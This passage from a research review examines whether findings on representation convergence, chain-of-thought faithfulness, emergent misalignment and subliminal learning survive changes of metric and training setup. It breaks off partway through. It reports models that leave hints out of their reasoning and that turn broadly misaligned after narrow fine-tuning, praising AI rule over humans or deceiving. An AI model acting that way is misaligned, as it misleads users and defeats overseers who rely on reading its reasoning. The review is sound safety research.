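CKA has a problem with wide models, meaning those with long vectors. Because unrelated long vectors are nearly perpendicular, each table has large numbers on the diagonal, where it compares an item with itself, and small numbers elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d numbers each,

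CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, this is 0.11 when the width d is 128 and 0.80 when d is 4,096. By contrast, the expected share of common neighbors is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

Depth also inflates the score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With more layers, there are more chances for a high score by luck. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so raw similarity can increase with size even between unrelated models.

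Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the texts so that pictures no longer match, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle applies to all layers at once. Several hundred shuffles show what scores the same two models get when there is no real correspondence. If c is the 95th percentile of these scores, then

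calibrated score = (observed − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if this is negative

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with c = 0.80 has a calibrated score of only 0.25, while a neighbor overlap of 0.30 with c = 0.02 has one of 0.29.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
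|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors (10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in neighbor agreement survived almost unchanged, while the trend in global similarity largely vanished, although linear CKA still showed a moderate correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but there was little sign that global similarity grows as models improve.

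Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other. A CKA variant sensitive to exact distances between close items showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to share the same neighbors but not the same distances between them.

### Is it about neighborhoods or about distances?

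You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the measures in this comparison differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbors is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the global trend vanished.

To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length, and counted the links shared by each pair of models' trees. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the proportion shared generally rose with model size.

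They then gave each shared link or neighbor a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in model 1) − log(length in model 2)| / τ)

after putting both models on a common scale. A smaller τ is stricter. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and nearly zero at τ = 0.01. Stricter weights are bound to lower the scores, and at τ = 0.01 only about 6% of the original alignment remained on either measure. The more telling result is that the increase with model capability also flattened, both for neighbors and for trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on distances.

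The evidence about distances is convincing, but global convergence is less well supported. A minimum spanning tree links every item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree measure is therefore partly local, which may be why it tracked neighbor agreement so closely across model pairs (a rank correlation of 0.97). Counting only the links between distant groups would be a better test of global convergence.

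### Wrong metrics and different questions

When two metrics disagree, one of them may be wrong, and testing both on a case with a known answer is a good way to find out. Raw CKA fails this test as a measure of convergence because it increases with width even for random vectors.

Two metrics can also give different results without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Mean ablation tests whether a circuit can pick the right name once the rest of the model has established that a name comes next. Zero ablation tests whether the circuit can do both steps on its own. Neighbor agreement and distance agreement are also separate properties, and models can share one without the other. In these cases, a result that changes with the metric isn't an artifact, as long as the researchers claim only what their metric measures.

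Even a sound procedure can give a number that is easy to misread. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resample ablation, the circuit got 0% right, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and carried information about that sport into the model, so the low score isn't evidence that the circuit itself is biased toward wrong answers.

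For safety, the right question to ask about a circuit depends on how someone plans to use it. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know whether the ability disappears when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left alone. Faithfulness is measured by the opposite experiment, which keeps the circuit and ablates the rest. Even if a circuit scores high, a redundant pathway or a new phrasing of the prompt could bring the ability back after the circuit is ablated.

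## Do measures of honest reasoning measure something else?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it is far easier to read than a circuit. If it shows how the model reached its answer, developers can check it for signs of deception or cheating. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that nothing guarantees the text matches the model's actual reasoning.

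A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. (Circuit faithfulness is a different concept.) Nobody can observe that process directly, so every existing test is a proxy, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes.

### Removing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning of a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tasks, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If it doesn't change, the reasoning may be post hoc, meaning the model would have given the same answer anyway. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

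To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used a measure that took less computation, which was how often a model's answer changes when it answers without reasoning. On six of the eight tasks, the answer changed more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for smaller or larger ones. The researchers concluded that a model gives faithful reasoning on a task only within a certain range of ability. Smaller models may be unable to use the reasoning, and larger ones may not need it. If so, people who need trustworthy explanations might have to choose a weaker model.

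Lanham and colleagues also warned that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model that can add two numbers without writing anything down might describe its method accurately.

### A model that always answers "A"

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. They reported the reverse of Lanham's measure:

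unfaithfulness = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning

The trend partly reappeared. In the Pythia family, unfaithfulness fell as models grew to 1 billion parameters and then rose. In Llama 2, it rose with size from the smallest model tested, which has 7 billion parameters. The FLAN-T5 family showed no clear trend on its own, and its results deserve little trust because the published figures for three model sizes on one test of 2,376 questions are identical to two decimal places, which suggests an error.

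Weak models often prefer a particular letter whatever the question. The smallest Pythia model got 100% on TruthfulQA without reasoning, because the correct option in that dataset is always "A". When the researchers shuffled the options, it got 26%.

To correct for such preferences, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time. They then calculated

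corrected score = unfaithfulness / share of questions with the same letter both times

Suppose the answers of three hypothetical models don't depend at all on their written reasoning. Each question has four options, and the correct answer is equally likely to be any letter.

| Model | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
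| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

All three models should look equally unfaithful. On the original measure, the model that always answers "A" looks completely unfaithful, while the guesser looks mostly faithful because its answer changes 75% of the time. The correction gives these two models the same score, but gives the model that knows the answers a score four times as high.

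In the real data, the correction sharply lowered the unfaithfulness scores of weak models relative to strong ones. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original scores but 74% in the corrected ones. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the measure captures faithfulness at all. Results from the invented models suggest that the formula itself creates part of the correlation. A model that knows the answer changes its letter when the answer moves, which makes the denominator smaller and the score higher.

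The researchers also tried a correction without a ratio, shuffling the options between the two conditions. On three tasks, the smallest Pythia model's unfaithfulness fell from 99–100% to 23–25%. The correlation with accuracy was even stronger (R² = 0.862), but some correlation is unavoidable here too. On an easy science test, the largest Llama 2 model got about 91.6% right without reasoning and 91.1% with it, so its two sets of answers had to match on at least 82.7% of questions, however honest its reasoning was.

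The rise in unfaithfulness across the larger Pythia models looks like an artifact of option order. The published scores, averaged over the eight tasks, are 24%, 29% and 30% for the models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights when the options are in their original order. When the researchers shuffled the options once and used the new order in both conditions, the averages fell with model size, from 36% to 32% to 29%. These models also performed close to chance, so they had little ability for reasoning to improve. The Llama 2 trend barely changed, with scores of 59%, 60% and 65% in the original order and 58%, 60% and 65% after shuffling.

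Bentham and colleagues could not test Lanham's models, which are not public, so it is unknown whether letter preferences affected the original result. The finding that larger models' answers often depend less on written reasoning seems sound. But larger models may need written reasoning less, so the finding doesn't show that their reasoning is less honest.

### Metrics that fail when the model is wrong

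A more direct way to test a metric is to compare it with human judgments of individual chains of thought. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) does this with about 1,300 labeled examples from four models. It measures how often a metric ranks an unfaithful example above a faithful one, where a rate of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One standard metric removes each step of the reasoning in turn and calculates

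average over steps of |P(answer, all steps) − P(answer, one step removed)|

where P is the probability the model gives to its original answer. A high value is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, since the answer depends on the steps. Used this way, the metric scored 0.349, clearly worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step, while a justification written to fit a particular answer falls apart. This is the same difficulty as with Lanham's measure: the metric detects dependence on the text, and a capable model may not depend on it.

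Simply knowing that the answer was wrong scored 0.696, at least as well as any of the metrics, because 69% of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers. The results therefore look different for right and wrong answers:

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, used in reverse | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Whether earlier steps support each step | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Language model as judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

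No metric did detectably better than chance on wrong answers. A language model that read the question and the reasoning did better, but it was also less accurate on wrong answers than on right ones. This matters for oversight because people most need to understand a model's reasoning when it makes a mistake.

The results come from a single set of human labels, and the annotators probably knew which answers were right. The 69% figure also depends on which version of the labels is used, since an earlier version gives 52%. On wrong answers, the margin of error for step removal extends to 0.598, so step removal may still have a modest ability to detect unfaithfulness.

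### Planting a hint

Another kind of test adds a hint to the question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

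These rates depend on the method used to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to check the remaining cases raised it to 82.6%. A single Claude model, which was supposed to count a hint only if the reasoning treated it as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

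The gap was much larger for hints in which someone suggests an answer, where the panel method gave 97.3% and the Claude judge gave 53.9%. The panel method accepted 883 cases that the Claude judge rejected, while the reverse happened in only 2. Both numbers could be right, because mentioning a hint is different from admitting to relying on it. But the choice of method also changed which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first out of 12 with the panel method and seventh with the Claude judge.

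The kind of hint matters too. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time, so no single percentage can describe how honest it is about hints.

Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 5 of those 20 would have switched after any small change to the prompt. A perfectly honest model would then mention the hint in only 15 of the 20 cases and score 75%. Angdembay and colleagues gave a Llama model hints that pointed to the right answer on questions it had first answered wrongly. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of the questions that had supposedly needed it.

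*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by planting wrong answers in open-ended questions that the model had already answered correctly. The model is unlikely to give the planted answer by chance when it has no list of options.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

A forum post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave many influences out of their explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, build on this to argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then tested this reasoning in other ways.

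When they replaced it with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. By that test, the reasoning was faithful because the answer depended on it. They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the route through the reasoning, they kept the original question but swapped in reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint:

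indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

With the professor hint, this value was reliably above zero for every model and task, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence even when it didn't mention the hint.

This shows that the text affects the answer, but not that the text is honest. If the model argued for B only because the professor favored B, the argument would still make B more likely. A reader would see a real cause of the answer without learning that the professor's opinion had prompted the argument.

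Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k hint-following answers mentions the hint. For one model, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 answers and the professor hint, but it hardly rose with two less conspicuous hints. They take the increase as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete, and argue that if honest answers came at random, the chance would rise similarly for every hint.

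Arithmetic contradicts this, because different rates of mentioning the hint are enough to produce both a steep curve and a nearly flat one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If each has a 0.5% chance, it is only 8%. Even at the 10% rate, a monitor that reads only one answer would miss the hint 90% of the time.

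The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The comparisons with other metrics held up when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, so these errors probably don't explain those results.

### Which conclusions depend on the measure?

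Models sometimes leave out a factor that influenced their answer. This holds across many models, several kinds of hint and all three of Young's scoring methods. Even under the most generous method, 17% of cases contained no acknowledgment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought needs further checks before anyone treats it as an explanation, and this evidence is enough to support that position. The paper still recommends using chains of thought for monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava's results don't contradict that.

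Reliance on written reasoning varies widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of tasks whether they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. A few comparisons between models also hold across methods. Seed-1.6-Flash came last and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came first or second with each of Young's three methods.

The claim that larger models reason less faithfully is based mostly on tests of whether models' answers change when their reasoning is removed, and the results of these tests are hard to separate from ability. Exact rates of honesty, and most rankings of models, depend on a single definition of what counts as acknowledging a hint. The claim that most reasoning is unfaithful relies on hint tests and is much weaker under other metrics.

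Researchers also disagree about how far to trust those other metrics. *CASE* (2026) cites a comparison by Zaman and Srivastava as evidence that cutting reasoning short and replacing it with filler are among the most reliable tests. Angdembay and colleagues cite the same pair's work as evidence that prominent metrics often fail to beat random baselines. Both findings can be true if even the best metrics are weak.

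Finally, most hint tests use questions that a model can answer without writing anything down. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objects that taking an easy hint needs very little hidden reasoning. The post limits its pessimistic conclusion about catching rare, catastrophic behavior to settings like this, where written reasoning isn't necessary. A model might have to reveal more on tasks it can solve only by writing out its reasoning, but these tests can't show whether it would.

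## Is emergent misalignment robust to how the model is trained and scored?

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It worries safety researchers because companies often fine-tune models for narrow purposes. Reported rates range from 0% to about 50%, partly because of differences in training settings and scoring rules.

### Insecure code and its controls

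Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in a February 2025 preprint and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

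When the researchers asked about other things, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, some answers said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed much less of the effect.

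The team compared these models with three kinds of control:

- Models trained in a very similar way on secure code.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreak fine-tuning.

None of the control models became misaligned in the same way. Unlike the jailbroken models, the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. The second control is the most informative because it uses the same insecure code and changes only the apparent reason for writing it. The researchers suspect that the intent behind the answers affects what the model learns.

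These controls rule out the simplest kind of artifact. If a poor learning rate had just damaged the model, it should have damaged the secure-code version too. But the controls don't show how large the effect would be at other settings or with other questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown no misalignment before. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model told to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training data.

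### How an answer becomes a misalignment rate

Another language model, the judge, gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 for alignment and a separate one for coherence. By the usual convention, an answer is misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The rate is then

misaligned and coherent answers / all coherent answers

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing answers to see how much these choices matter. In one set, from a model that Kaczér and colleagues had trained on a legal dataset, the misalignment rate was 26.9% when a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% when it counted as misaligned. So about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30, which makes sense if the judge tends to give round scores.

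There is a simple way to avoid this problem. A judge assigns a probability p(k) to each possible score k, and researchers can take the average

score = Σ k p(k) / Σ p(k)

instead of the single most likely number. If a judge puts 55% on a score of 30 and 45% on a score of 20, the most likely score is 30 but the average is 25.5. Averages rarely land exactly on the cutoff, and with this method the legal model's rate was 32.7% under either rule.

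Averaging doesn't remove differences between judges. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences and had two judges score the same answers. Under the strict cutoff, which excludes scores of exactly 30, the misalignment rate was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini. Including those scores raised the GPT-5 mini rate to 12.9%.

The coherence cutoff can also change the rate, because answers that fail it are left out of the denominator. Suppose two models each give 20 harmful, coherent answers out of 400. If all of the first model's answers are coherent but half of the second's are not, the first has a rate of 5% and the second 10%.

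### A rate of a few percent is hard to interpret

Many experiments sample 50 answers to each of eight questions, for a total of 400. If the true rate of misaligned answers is 2%, such a test will usually find between 3 and 14 of them, or roughly 0.8% to 3.5%. Two models with true rates of 2% and 4% can easily look the same, or appear in the wrong order. Researchers would need about 1,100 answers from each model to tell them apart reliably.

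Even that figure is correct only if the answers are independent, which they aren't. If a model gives bad answers to only one or two questions, collecting more answers to the same eight questions won't show how it behaves in general. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

Researchers also need a baseline to interpret a low misalignment rate. The model trained on harmless aesthetic-preference data had a rate of 5.9% with averaged scores. Gupta and colleagues note that Kaczér and colleagues reported only 4.0% for a model trained on misaligned code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that bad content in the training data caused the behavior, unless researchers compare it with the rate for a model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts.

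The original GPT-4o result still holds. With 400 answers, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the controls' rates were far below 20%. The problem is worst for open models trained on insecure code, whose misaligned answers are rare. Researchers have mostly used these models to study the effect of training settings.

### LoRA rank

In the FAR.AI article *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed that emergent misalignment comes from LoRA's limited capacity. A small adapter may be too limited to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so it might fit the training data better by strengthening something the model already has, such as a general malicious persona. If so, misalignment should be low at very low ranks (where the adapter can learn little), highest at intermediate ranks, and low again at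 high ranks.

Cundy fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, using three seeds for each. Average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, but the overall rate was only around 2%. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one about being granted a wish, and other questions followed different patterns. Cundy reports these caveats and also notes that models with lower loss answered in code more often. Such answers tend to get lower coherence scores and so be excluded from the count.

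Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, also confounds the comparison between ranks. Cundy used a 4-bit version of the model only for the five highest ranks, those above 192, so their lower rates can't be attributed to rank alone. The effect of quantization can't be estimated reliably either, because Cundy didn't run any rank both with and without it.

Limited capacity can't fully explain the misalignment. It was still statistically significant at high ranks, where LoRA should behave much like full fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues (2025) also produced misalignment with full fine-tuning.

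### Training loss and the optimizer

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, in most of the cases they tested, misalignment rose as training loss on the bad data fell. A comparison between two datasets or two models can therefore be misleading if one run learned its training data better than the other.

The team then looked for a way to make a model learn the same data with less harm. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment difference among these pairs shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, roughly following a power law. Sampling noise would be expected to produce this pattern, because the largest of many differences is inflated when each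 score is based on few answers. The schedules probably had little real effect on alignment.

The choice of optimizer seems to matter much more. In a forum post about a 2026 paper written with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports a sweep over four sizes of Qwen3 model, four optimizers, four datasets and two batch sizes. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold with the optimizer. Lion caused the most misalignment and Muon preserved alignment best; both are newer alternatives to Adam. Learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through their effect on the final training loss, but the optimizers still produced different amounts of misalignment when the loss was the same.

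The proposed explanation concerns the shape of the change that LoRA makes. Any LoRA addition can be written as a sum of separate directions,

BA = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each s is the strength of one direction. Adam and Lion put most of the strength into a handful of directions, while Muon spreads it almost evenly. To test whether this matters, the team added a penalty that favors an even spread. Alignment improved substantially with Adam and Lion, at almost no cost in training loss. With Adam, the penalty eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

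This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the proposed cause directly. It also fits the decline Cundy found at high ranks, where the adapter has more directions available. But spread can't explain all the differences between the optimizers. Lion remained much worse than Muon even with the penalty. Plain SGD had the most concentrated changes, and the penalty made it worse, although SGD had learned the training data far less well.

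The team ran the optimizers mostly with default settings, so the sevenfold range applies to these optimizers as people commonly use them. Cooper and colleagues' earlier comparison of Adam and SGD shows how much such a ranking can depend on an untuned setting.

### Do some models resist it?

Turner and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased with model size, except in Google's Gemma family. Jason and coauthors tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 235 billion weights. They found roughly the same rate of misalignment in every model with more than 1 billion weights, and no consistent difference between families.

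Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found very large differences between models. Their benchmark, EMERGE, replaces the eight questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behavior at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, its shift is

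Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The team fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and averaged the shifts. The last two columns are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Share of coherent answers | Score on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
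| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Every run used the same learning rate, LoRA rank and single pass over the data, but the same settings can change one model much more than another. The two models that seem most resistant to misalignment are also the ones whose coherence barely changed, so fine-tuning may have had little effect on them overall. Ministral, at the other extreme, lost coherence and ability as well as alignment, and the researchers warn that some of its score may reflect that damage.

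One proposed explanation for Qwen3.8-27B's result is its hybrid design. LoRA changed the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers and left another pathway in the other 48 untouched. Gemma-4-31B's result is harder to attribute to undertraining, since the model still shifted by 0.425 on deception.

Comparing these models at equal training loss would help show whether they really differ in how easily they become misaligned. More seeds would also help, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs.

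### The "mirage" study

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that emergent misalignment is fragile. They studied whether a model can move back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and about 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one.

The researchers trained the model in three phases, either on bad, then good, then bad advice, or on good, then bad, then good advice. They ran both orders with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter and again with rank-32 LoRA applied to many parts of the network. At regular points during training, they asked the model the usual eight questions, sampled 50 answers to each and had GPT-4o mini score them with the usual cutoffs.

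Training on bad advice quickly made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. Training on good advice then appeared to reverse the misalignment after only about 40 examples, and the change seemed to last, because a second phase of bad advice had little effect. If this result held, a developer could protect a model from misalignment with a small amount of good data.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The researchers rewrote the answers to have similar lengths and repeated the experiment, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared too, but the evidence in the body is less clear for this than for the loss of protection.

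The paper doesn't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, so the good phase may have trained the model more strongly than the bad one. The rewriting may also have changed the answers in ways other than length. Before the rewriting, the rank-32 model still became misaligned when it trained on the long safe answers first. Training on those answers therefore can't have been enough to protect a model, so the order of the phases must also have mattered.

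The second failure concerns a claim about the inside of the network. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden change of direction in the adapter's weights around the time that misalignment appeared, which they called a phase transition. Rao and colleagues looked for it by comparing the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

a = v(t−5) − v(t)

b = v(t+5) − v(t)

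similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn around and go back. It spiked near step 200 of the first bad phase, but the spike didn't correspond to the misalignment rate. In later phases, the similarity had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse.

This is a reasonable basis for doubting that the spike is a general warning sign, but it doesn't refute the original observation. The published paper compares a spike from the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 adapter, so we might not expect the two to coincide. The later phases are also a different test, because the network had already learned the misaligned direction and might not have to learn it again.

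Betley and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the behavior changes suddenly. They tracked Qwen coding models through training with five seeds, scoring sampled answers and also measuring the probability that the model gave to misaligned options. This probability diverged from its value in the secure-code models after about 40 steps, then rose steadily. A sharp jump in the usual rate could therefore be partly due to the cutoff of 30, much as exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden.

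The mirage study concludes that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust emergent misalignment is. Its data support a narrower claim. Misalignment appeared with both versions of LoRA, and matching the answer lengths made it easier to bring back, but the lasting cure and the internal warning sign both failed. The study covers a single model and mainly one dataset, and it doesn't report how many seeds it used. The paper also notes that its results don't mean the effect is absent.

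Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that realignment works. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, they misaligned models with many kinds of data and then trained them on good answers. Good answers on almost any topic and type of task brought misalignment close to zero. Their results don't settle how quickly realignment works, or whether it survives further training on bad data.

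### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

Much of the best evidence that the effect is general comes from model organisms, models trained to show an unwanted behavior so that researchers can study it. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on three new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Misalignment rates reached 40%, far higher than training on insecure code usually produces in open models. The effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and even with a single rank-1 adapter. At these rates, a slightly different scoring cutoff or an unlucky sample can't explain the difference from a model without this fine-tuning.

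In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice on only one subject. When they added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, the model learned the narrow behavior without becoming broadly misaligned.

Of the two solutions, the general one reached a lower loss and held up better when the researchers perturbed the weights. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. Fine-tuning on different datasets led to the same direction in the model's activations. Separate runs would be unlikely to agree like this if a lucky seed or an odd adapter were producing the effect.

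This account would also explain why emergent misalignment is sensitive to settings. When two solutions fit the training data, anything that makes one easier to reach can change which one the model learns. The KL penalty does this, and the penalty on concentrated LoRA changes may too. Emergent misalignment therefore depends on how the model is fine-tuned, plausibly because common methods make the broad solution easier to reach, and a developer can change which solution is easier.

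Other results make it less likely that the effect is a narrow technical artifact. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, which hadn't had the extra training that makes a model a safe assistant. Zhang and colleagues produced it with heavily downvoted answers to chemistry questions. People had written those answers, so the effect doesn't require text from another AI. The most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, though less. Domingues and colleagues compared 12 of their 13 datasets against good answers to the same prompts, and the good answers caused almost no shift. Researchers have also seen similar misalignment in models that learned to cheat on their tasks.

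### How broad is the misalignment?

The claim that emergent misalignment is broad rests on a small set of questions, some of which are close to the training data. For example, asking how to make a quick buck is close to the training data of a model trained on risky financial advice. This overlap may help to explain a result from EMERGE. On the original eight questions, models trained on incorrect financial advice had an average misalignment rate of 18%, compared with 17% for models trained on sycophantic answers and 8% for models trained on false ones. Across the wider benchmark, the financial models had changed less than half as much as either of the others.

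Askin and colleagues tested how misalignment spreads across subjects and tasks. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), trained models on one combination at a time, and tested them on all twelve. In Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks, and it was usually strongest when the training and test tasks were the same. Many standard experiments train a model on bad advice and then ask it for more advice, so they probably make the effect look broader than it would if they tested the full range of tasks people use models for.

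The original eight questions can also miss real changes. Averaged over the eight models in EMERGE, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale of the benchmark's wider test. The zero rate looks like a failure to reproduce the first experiment in these models, at least with one pass over the data and a low learning rate.

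Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, the eight-question rate tracked the average shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It was much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. When two models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, about four times what measurement noise would produce. Most of these largest differences were in deception, which developers would probably least want to miss.

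## Is subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Unlike the visibly bad data that leads to emergent misalignment, this data would look fine to a developer who read it. In June 2026, one research group called the effect an artifact of LoRA. By November, another group had traced part of the evidence for that claim to a badly chosen learning rate.

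### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The standard experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love owls."
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
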